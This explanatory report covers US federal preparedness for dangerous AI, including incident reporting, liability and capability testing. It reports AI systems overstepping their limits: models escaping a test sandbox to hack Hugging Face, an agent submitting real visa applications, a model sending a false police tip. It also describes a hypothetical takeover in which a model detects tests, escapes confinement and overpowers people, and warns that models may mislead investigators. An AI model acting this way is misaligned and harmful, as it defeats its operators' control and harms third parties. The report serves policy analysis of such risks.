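# How the US federal government could prepare for AI systems that threaten public safety

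## What the government would be preparing for

Preparedness for AI emergencies is a government's ability to find out that an AI system could seriously harm the public, judge how grave the danger is, and act in time. The systems at issue are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of private companies build them and employ the people who know most about what a new model can do. The early signs of trouble may therefore appear inside a company that is not required to report them, unlike the early signs of a hurricane or an epidemic.

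*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into detection, escalation and response. Officials detect a threat when information about it reaches them. They escalate it when someone recognises the information as alarming and passes it to people senior enough to act, and the response is what those people then do. Any of these can fail while the others work. An engineer may notice a worrying ability halfway through a model's training and have no duty to report it. A junior official may hear of it and not know whom to call, or may reach a superior who does not see why a model that is good at AI research should concern national security. A superior who does see why may find that no one has planned a response.

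Preparedness concerns what the government itself knows and can do, whereas regulation sets rules for companies. The government can prepare whether or not such rules exist. Wasil and colleagues take as their model the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which was created in the aftermath of COVID-19 to spot biological threats, keep plans ready and inform the president. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), relies heavily on the distinction and presents preparedness as a way to manage the dangers of AI without burdensome rules.

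Some proposals for preparedness also include regulation. CNAS wants officials to draft a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail, and Wasil and colleagues propose government auditors inside AI companies and possible bans on publishing certain models. Preparedness and regulation are still worth distinguishing, because strict rules alone do not make a government ready. Companies could send every test result the law requires to an agency where no one can interpret them.

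### Three emergencies

Wasil and colleagues work from three hypothetical scenarios, which they consider plausible but do not present as forecasts: loss of control over an AI system, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model, and a biological weapon developed using an AI model. Researchers disagree about some of the underlying assumptions, notably that AI will greatly speed up AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of the systems they build.

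Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. In one scenario, a company's previous model had made its research two to three times as fast, and its new model raises that to about ten times. The company fears a less careful rival, so it hands the model more and more of the research. Tests show that the model can find flaws in the software that confines it. It can also recognise when it is being tested, so evaluators can no longer assume that it will behave as well outside tests. The safety team asks for a slowdown, and the leadership refuses. Before long, few employees understand the experiments, and earlier versions of the same AI have designed most of the security measures around it. Eventually the system copies itself to computers outside the company and gathers the means to overpower human opposition.

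Wasil and colleagues concede that their takeover scenario is unlikely, but its earlier steps matter more for policy because they think the government could act then to prevent a takeover. Officials could interview researchers at the three to five leading developers every month, test models that companies use only internally, and staff a telephone line for worried employees. Testing internal models matters because companies often run their most capable models in-house long before the public sees them, as Joe O'Brien notes in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of expert comments by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. If a warning arrives, Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt the model's development, secure it against theft and convene experts within 48 hours. This plan presumes that the government has the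 legal power to order the halt and that someone senior takes the warning seriously. In the scenario, no one senior does. Security officials have heard of runaway AI research but rank it below misuse by criminals and competition with China.

In the theft scenario, a foreign government steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. The cautious company that developed the model has paused development because its safeguards are not ready, and it limits access to the weights, but its security cannot keep out a determined state. The foreign government obtains the weights, probably through an insider, and uses the model to build stronger successors. It may then lose control of those successors, or it may keep control and use them for cyber and military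 attacks.

Nearly every useful measure against the theft of a model's weights has to be taken before they are stolen. Intelligence agencies might detect a planned theft. The government might then help secure the data centre, warn off the suspected attacker or disrupt the attacker's operations before the theft. For the most dangerous systems, Wasil and colleagues would move the research into a national laboratory with no connection to outside networks. Once the weights are stolen, they see few options other than an agreement among everyone who holds a copy.

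A cyberattack carried out with AI's help does not require theft, and the 2024 scenarios cover it only briefly. In such an attack, a model finds a software flaw that the software's maker does not know about and writes code to exploit it. An attacker then uses that code against a hospital or a power company before anyone has issued a fix. Only a few experts used to be able to find such flaws and write the code to exploit them, so many flaws went unnoticed for years. The AI company Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the latest models had sharply cut the cost, effort and expertise involved. The government can influence who gets access to such a model, how quickly defenders find and repair the same flaws, and how well a victim limits the damage. Repairs still work after the model has spread, unlike most measures against theft.

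In the biological scenario, a company decides to release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, even though the company's own tests have shown that the model has dangerous abilities. Engineers add safeguards. Some scientists doubt that these will hold, but the executives side with the scientists who are confident. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards. The model then reduces the skill and money needed to make a biological weapon, helps people design pathogens that DNA suppliers' order screening does not detect, and makes it possible to create agents that spread more easily and kill more of those infected.

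Interviews or a whistleblower could have brought the scientists' doubts to the government before publication. Wasil and colleagues also propose letting officials prohibit a release or require the developer to first make the case that the risk is acceptably low. After publication, the remaining barriers are DNA order screening and ordinary epidemic preparedness, both of which are outside AI policy. In this scenario, government scientists have studied the danger and briefed their superiors, who accept that it is real but have little idea how to intervene.

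In two of the three scenarios, the decisive event is the weights leaving the developer's control, because nobody can recall them. In both, a government that had built only the capacity to respond would be too late to contain the model and could deal only with the consequences. Wasil and colleagues also briefly describe three dangers that fit this scheme less well: a system that does five to ten years of military research in one year, a war that starts because one power fears another's AI will undermine its nuclear deterrent, and a coup by the leaders of an AI company.

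### What models can already do

Current models have come closest to these scenarios in hacking. In the weeks before April 2026, Anthropic used an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human steering.

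Anthropic held that model back from general release, but about nine weeks later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that an automatic safeguard passes riskier requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of defenders received Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. By October the company was offering vetted security professionals three levels of access with looser filters, covering Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos 5.1. A filter and a vetting process therefore keep ordinary customers from using the strongest hacking abilities, but neither would restrict someone who stole the model's weights.

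The public evidence on biology is thinner. Anthropic considers its models capable enough in the field to need special safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change in August that diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, so that users could get help with a wider range of biological work. The company had evidently concluded that most of the earlier diversions were unnecessary. The change shows how a developer separates ordinary questions from dangerous ones, but it does not establish how far an untrained person could get towards a weapon. That requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. A software flaw is easier to demonstrate, since anyone with the right program can check that the attack works.

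In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a loss-of-control incident in which models escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into other systems. It was the first publicly known case of its kind, according to CNAS. The incident was far from runaway research, but it resembles one of the middle steps in the scenario, where a model gets through the software meant to contain it.

### Three capacities

CNAS starts with a problem common to all these cases. Policy should be based on evidence, but AI changes faster than governments usually study a problem and legislate, and protective measures take time to build. A government that waits for complete evidence may not get it until a disaster happens. CNAS therefore recommends investing in three capacities that are useful under a wide range of futures.

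Situational awareness is the ability to track AI capabilities and understand what they mean for national security. It depends on information from companies, protection for whistleblowers, the government's own tests, and access to models before release. CNAS doubts that voluntary sharing will be enough in the long run, because companies will have more to lose from it as the stakes rise.

Agile policymaking is the ability to change the rules quickly and proportionately when a risk materialises. Much of the work happens beforehand, when officials write contingency plans for particular scenarios, decide which agency will lead, and determine what existing law lets the government order. This preparation is missing in the biological scenario, where everyone knows about the danger but no one has a measure ready.

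Incident response is the ability to contain the damage when an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. It requires emergency plans, rehearsals that include AI companies, and a review after each response to improve the next one.

Stronger defences, such as repairing software and screening DNA orders, do not fit neatly into any of the three. They reduce the harm from a dangerous model even if officials never learn that it exists. Staff and money limit all of this work. CNAS found that technical expertise is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up. It also found that those companies lack both the national-security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage the risks alone.

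### How federal policy got here

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the model weights, and the results of any safety tests, but it did not require them to run tests (Wasil and colleagues). President Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. A new order, published on 31 January (Federal Register 2025), called for an action plan and a review of all agency actions under the old one. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 put private innovation first. CNAS considered it an ambitious foundation for preparedness that still lacked detail, legal authority and dedicated resources.

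A law-firm analysis on Mondaq names Anthropic's Mythos and a comparable OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the catalyst for Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 after a postponement. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced that it would not make Mythos generally available and would give it to selected companies to secure their software. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had released such models before. Anthropic was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials.

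Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called parts of the June order "a rehash" of Biden's 2023 order, according to the newspaper Eastern Mirror. But the June order is narrower in scope. Biden's reporting requirements were compulsory and covered models that could help make biological weapons or evade human control. The review in the June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is optional and concerns only hacking, so it addresses only part of what Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to prepare for.

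On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibility (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), so its report is due at the start of February 2027.

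## How officials learn of dangerous systems and incidents

A company can warn the government that a model has a dangerous ability, or may soon have one, before anyone has misused it. This gives defenders time to prepare. A company can also report incidents, including near misses. These reports record how systems failed in practice, which helps officials prevent further failures.

The federal government required advance notice from October 2023 until January 2025 and has relied on voluntary notice since. It has never had a general rule for reporting AI incidents, although the White House task force began demanding reports in October 2026.

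### Advance notice of capabilities

Biden's 2023 order applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, an amount of computing that only a few companies could afford. Developers had to report current and planned training runs to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It did not require anyone to run tests, so a company that had not tested for a dangerous ability had nothing to report about it.

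The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science-policy think tank, studied this arrangement while it was in force. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* found that BIS received the reports but had neither the responsibility nor the resources to coordinate a response, and that little of the information reached other agencies. It also warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting rule or a court might reject this use of the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty before any court had to decide.

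FAS wanted Congress to put the duty into law and build a warning system around it. The system would have three kinds of participant. Finders are the people who might first notice a dangerous ability, such as company staff, government testers and independent researchers. A coordinator would collect their reports, sort them by urgency and pass them to defenders, the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger.

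FAS illustrates the system with a hacking example. A company discovers during development that its new model can find and exploit software flaws without help. Worried about attacks on critical infrastructure, the company tells the coordinator, which forwards the report to CISA, the agency that advises infrastructure operators on cybersecurity. CISA confirms that the model can identify certain flaws in older systems. It then arranges a contract for the developer and the operators to use the model to find and repair those flaws.

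Each type of danger would have its own working group under a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council. FAS put the coordinator's initial budget at $8 million a year, enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. To make companies less reluctant to report, it proposed exempting reports from public-records requests and limiting some kinds of liability for those who file them.

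Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April 2026 came close to the FAS example, except that there was no coordinator and the company chose which defenders would get the model. Those defenders gained some lead time, but only because Anthropic decided to hold the model back, and nothing required the next developer to do the same.

FAS favoured BIS as coordinator because it already received the reports and knew the industry. It acknowledged a case for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, because companies might speak more freely to an institute within a non-regulatory agency. A harder problem is deciding which models the reporting duty should cover. FAS kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and wanted officials to have the power to change it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the computing thresholds in New York's AI law cannot account for AI agents,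 which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The danger from an agent also depends on how much it may do without supervision and where it is used. The same objection applies to the federal proposal, since a model below the threshold could still do harm with the right tools.

No general US law requires a developer to disclose an alarming new ability that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). California comes closest by requiring AI companies there with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Federal officials can read these published documents, and they can also learn about hacking abilities through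 the voluntary review under the June 2026 order.

Officials might not learn through either channel that a company had begun handing its research over to AI. This was the early step in the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues most wanted the government to notice. To address this gap, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a rule requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

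### Two incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The models reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), Hugging Face said an autonomous agent had reached its live systems and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, which programs use to log in to other programs.

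Both companies made the breach public. OpenAI published a technical report and let outside investigators examine what had happened (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). It also notified the European Union's AI Office. US law did not require this much openness. It is hard to know how much of it was due to OpenAI's candour, because the victim was a technology company that could give its own account.

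In the other incident, which involved no break-in, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. It filed one in May and 19 in August, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised.

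Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day, without naming the systems involved. An incomplete form looks like an ordinary applicant's mistake, so the department could hardly have discovered on its own that an AI model had sent it. The harm was trivial, but officials depend almost entirely on the developer to learn of this kind of incident.

Other disclosures in 2026 came later or went to the wrong place. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, but waited a month before emailing the government at a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment (Fischer and Presta describe both cases). Companies disclosed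 some incidents only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), and the number still undiscovered is unknown.

### Which reporting duties applied

Federal and state laws cover particular consequences of an AI incident. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Healthcare and financial firms must report certain leaks of personal information, and all 50 states have data breach laws. But Merken and Scarcella note that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour leaks no data, affects no investors and harms no consumers. The visa applications fit that description. The Hugging Face breach exposed data, but breach laws mostly cover personal information,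 and Hugging Face described the exposed data as internal datasets and credentials.

That leaves the laws written for AI developers. Fischer and Presta compare the main ones.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Yes | From the start of 2027 | Yes |
| **What developers must report** | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same incidents as in California | "Serious incidents": death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property |
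| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Hugging Face breach** | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Law not yet in force | OpenAI reported it, but experts disagree about whether it had to |

Illinois has a law much like New York's, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is probably because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only dangers on the scale of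 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The breach hurt nobody and was far below that scale.

Another category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The OpenAI models did get around controls, but officials would also have had to find deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk for the breach to qualify. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's standard. New York and Illinois will set a shorter deadline for reports, but companies may almost never have to file them.

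The European threshold is lower but less certain. Fischer and Presta think that the Act's definition arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach, which caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance is not binding. Herbosch (2026) disagrees with Fischer and Presta in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, arguing that this breach was reportable but future incidents may not be. In Europe, unlike in California, a regulator received a report and could follow it up. The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began an inquiry.

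Reporting deadlines also help less than they seem to, because a developer can report only what it has noticed. In another case Anthropic disclosed in October, a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Because nearly all of that time had passed before Anthropic knew, a rule allowing 15 days from discovery would have changed little. A requirement to monitor models during tests and keep usable logs might have helped Anthropic discover the false tip weeks earlier.

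### The task force's demand

The White House reacted to the visa applications within a day. In a statement to Axios on 9 October, the task force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, calling this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. According to Aydogan, the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a message from the task force's leaders, who added that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

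No law clearly backs the demand. Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty in September, and Fischer and Presta still found none on 30 November. The accord that Trump signed with leading AI companies in late September does not create one either. Trump has called it "morally binding", which means a court could not enforce it. A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it has not become law. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

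The government can put some indirect pressure on companies. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads the public about the safety of its products, which could include hiding a known weakness. The Justice Department could argue that a company knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime. But these are powers to punish deception or harm, and they do not give any agency a general right to be told about incidents. A company that quietly fixes a problem without making any public claim about it may have broken no federal rule.

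At the October meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build the reporting process (the meeting was first reported in Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Reuters reported that Michael told the task force on 12 November that he was making progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. The task force has not announced a finished system.

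Michael's standards will have to define what counts as an incident. Voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October offers a starting point. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like such an incident. If Michael adopts that definition, federal officials would hear about many events that California does not require anyone to report.

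Nearly five weeks after the demand, the administration changed its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported that task force officials recommended at the 12 November meeting that agencies ease their liability policies. An official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private said that the standards for taking regulatory action over cyber incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing critical information. The task force wanted agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

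The administration's public account of the same meeting is more cautious. According to the spokesperson's statement cited by Reuters, members discussed ways to let operators of critical infrastructure disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Protecting these operators is different from protecting AI developers, because power companies and banks are usually the victims of such attacks, while an AI developer may be the source. Only the unnamed official described an offer to AI developers. Both accounts describe advice, which a company cannot rely on until the agency that might take action against it adopts a policy.

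### Threats and liability protection

An honest incident report records what failed, when the company's engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that this record is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent a repeat. FAS had earlier noted that companies may stay silent because they fear regulatory liability or the loss of trade secrets. Matias and Zhang think New York's new law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. The threat of liability can therefore reduce the number of incidents that officials hear about, and it may even discourage companies from looking too closely at their own logs.

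A penalty for concealment works differently, because a company can avoid it by reporting. But it deters concealment only if the company expects someone to find out. Independent researchers have exposed some incidents, which makes concealment riskier than it was. However, a victim who detects an intruding agent may be unable to tell whose it is, so GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator. The October demand was a weak deterrent because it named no penalty and created no new way to discover what companies had left out.

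Threats of liability for the incident itself are also weakened by uncertainty over who would be liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the administration's reliance on liability to lead to disputes over who pays when a model goes wrong. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is unclear who that is when a model acts on its own. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found no clear answer in existing law. Companies therefore face a risk they cannot measure, which may be the worst situation for honest reporting, since lawyers will advise caution while executives have little definite to fear from staying silent.

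Liability protection removes some of the risk of reporting, but how much depends on what the company fears. Federal agencies can promise restraint in their own enforcement, but they cannot stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from acting. They also cannot prevent bad publicity, which probably matters a good deal to companies that sell their models as safe. The protection also lasts only 12 months, after which an agency still has the report and could act on it unless it has promised not to.

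The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a precedent. It protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, or ways to defend against one, with each other and the government. Reuters reports that the industry sees the law as key to collective defence. EconoTimes notes that it is due to expire on 11 December 2026, so the existing protection may lapse while the administration is recommending a new one. The 2015 law was written for companies reporting threats from others, so it may not cover the most valuable part of an AI incident report, which is the developer's account of how its own controls failed.

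Events in 2026 do not show which approach works better. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach months before the task force existed, and Anthropic reported the visa applications before the task force made its demand. The late disclosures by OpenAI and Google came without a specific federal threat or an offer of protection. The November advice is too recent to have had a visible effect.

The reasoning above still supports combining a legal duty to report with penalties for concealment and limits on how regulators may use a prompt and honest report. FAS and GovAI both pair mandatory reporting with some protection for those who report. The administration has so far offered the protection without the duty, so a company can decline the offer and stay silent without penalty. The protection should not cover the careless conduct being reported, because a developer could then escape responsibility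 for a badly secured test by reporting it quickly. Regulators could avoid this by agreeing not to use the report itself as evidence while remaining free to act on what they learn elsewhere.

### Independent investigation

Even a prompt and honest report contains only what the company found and chose to include. GovAI uses the Hugging Face case to argue that such reports are not enough. The voluntary investigations in that case produced concrete lessons about how to build safer systems, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. California did not require a report on the incident. The EU does not require outside investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Another company could therefore repeat OpenAI's mistake without access to everything OpenAI learned from it.

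GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and several of its other proposals would make these possible. Companies' reporting duties would extend to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use of their models, which would cover cases like the two above. Rules would specify what data developers must preserve. After an investigation, the developer would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that it had made them. GovAI also proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly.

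The demand for preserved data is important because a model asked to explain its own actions may give investigators a false answer. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators can check a model's answers against logs it cannot alter, but only if the company kept those logs before it knew there was anything to investigate.

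LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a similar position. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its US work, calls voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting and the power to investigate serious incidents. Companies would then have to hand over logs and make engineers available, even when the answers embarrass them. The government would also need investigators who can understand the material, and CNAS found that most of that expertise is inside the companies. Companies could fairly object that an outside team might expose trade secrets or unrepaired security flaws, so investigators would need strict rules on what to publish.

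For now, the September accord comes closest to providing outside scrutiny. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies that signed the accord agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, and that the companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. These auditors may find problems that a developer has missed. But the accord is nonbinding, and an auditor whom the developer selects and pays is less independent than the investigators GovAI envisions.

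## How dangerous capabilities are tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Officials need these tests to find out what a model could do before anyone misuses it, because incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. The federal government's main civilian tester is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly called the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. It is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. CAISSI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has published detailed accounts of its results and of one serious mistake.

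Evaluators mostly use three methods. Question sets test a model's knowledge, and agent tasks test what it can do on its own, often in a simulated computer network. Uplift trials compare how well people do with the model and without it. A question set is easy to run on dozens of models, while an uplift trial can take a laboratory a whole summer.

### One evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a threat narrow enough to test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines the threat of a person with almost no laboratory experience using AI models to build a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers wanted to know whether the models' high scores on written biology tests meant that the models would help such a person get further in a real laboratory.

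The next step is to break the threat into tasks that participants can safely attempt. Hong and colleagues used three core tasks as stand-ins for the full process: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus commonly used in laboratories. Participants also had to learn to handle small volumes of liquid and measure RNA. The 153 participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and a list of objectives, but no instructions for reaching them. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

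Evaluators then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. Tests will understate the danger if the model refuses to answer or the user doesn't know how to ask. In this trial, participants used leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, and everyone had four hours of training in using such models.

The results also need a baseline, because some people would succeed without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the models. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

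Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The individual tasks were somewhat more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

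After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated the uplift on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. In the chat logs, the AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, which may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

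The last step is to judge the risk from the score. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex laboratory work. The result is reassuring about novices using those models, but it does not cover trained biologists or newer frontier models, which are much more capable. The risk also depends on things that no trial of this kind measures, such as how many people would try, whether they could get the materials and how many people a success could kill. If a success could kill thousands, officials cannot conclude from a statistically insignificant difference that there is no danger, especially when the data are consistent with a doubling in the number of novices who succeed.

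A trial can be cheaper if participants work only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited two groups. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. This design can cover many more topics than a laboratory trial, but it cannot show whether participants have the hands-on skill to carry out a plan.

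Uplift trials have no settled method yet. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run these trials and identifies methodological problems at every stage. Emerging solutions include standard libraries of tasks, which would make trials easier to compare. NIST is accepting comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027.

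### Question sets

The newest federal question set, DualChem, covers chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with CAISSI and released it on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

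DualChem also tests the models' judgement. Their assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to find out how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The accuracy figures are only indirect evidence of uplift, because they measure the models' answers and not what a novice could do with them. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored high on biology tests, yet those models gave novices little measurable help. An accuracy of 67% also means little without a comparison score from a working chemist or a student with a search engine.

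Scale keeps the questions private because a model that saw them during training could score well without being able to solve new problems. NIST is also collecting private material. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that a new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, shows how much private tests can change the result. DeepSeek's own figures made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, a mix of question sets and tasks for agents, and kept two of them private. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese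 model did badly.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| **PortBench** (private) | Rewriting software in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| **GPQA-Diamond** | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
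| **OTIS-AIME-2025** | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the scores, CAISSI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the student's ability and the question's difficulty together. If p is the chance that a model solves a task, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

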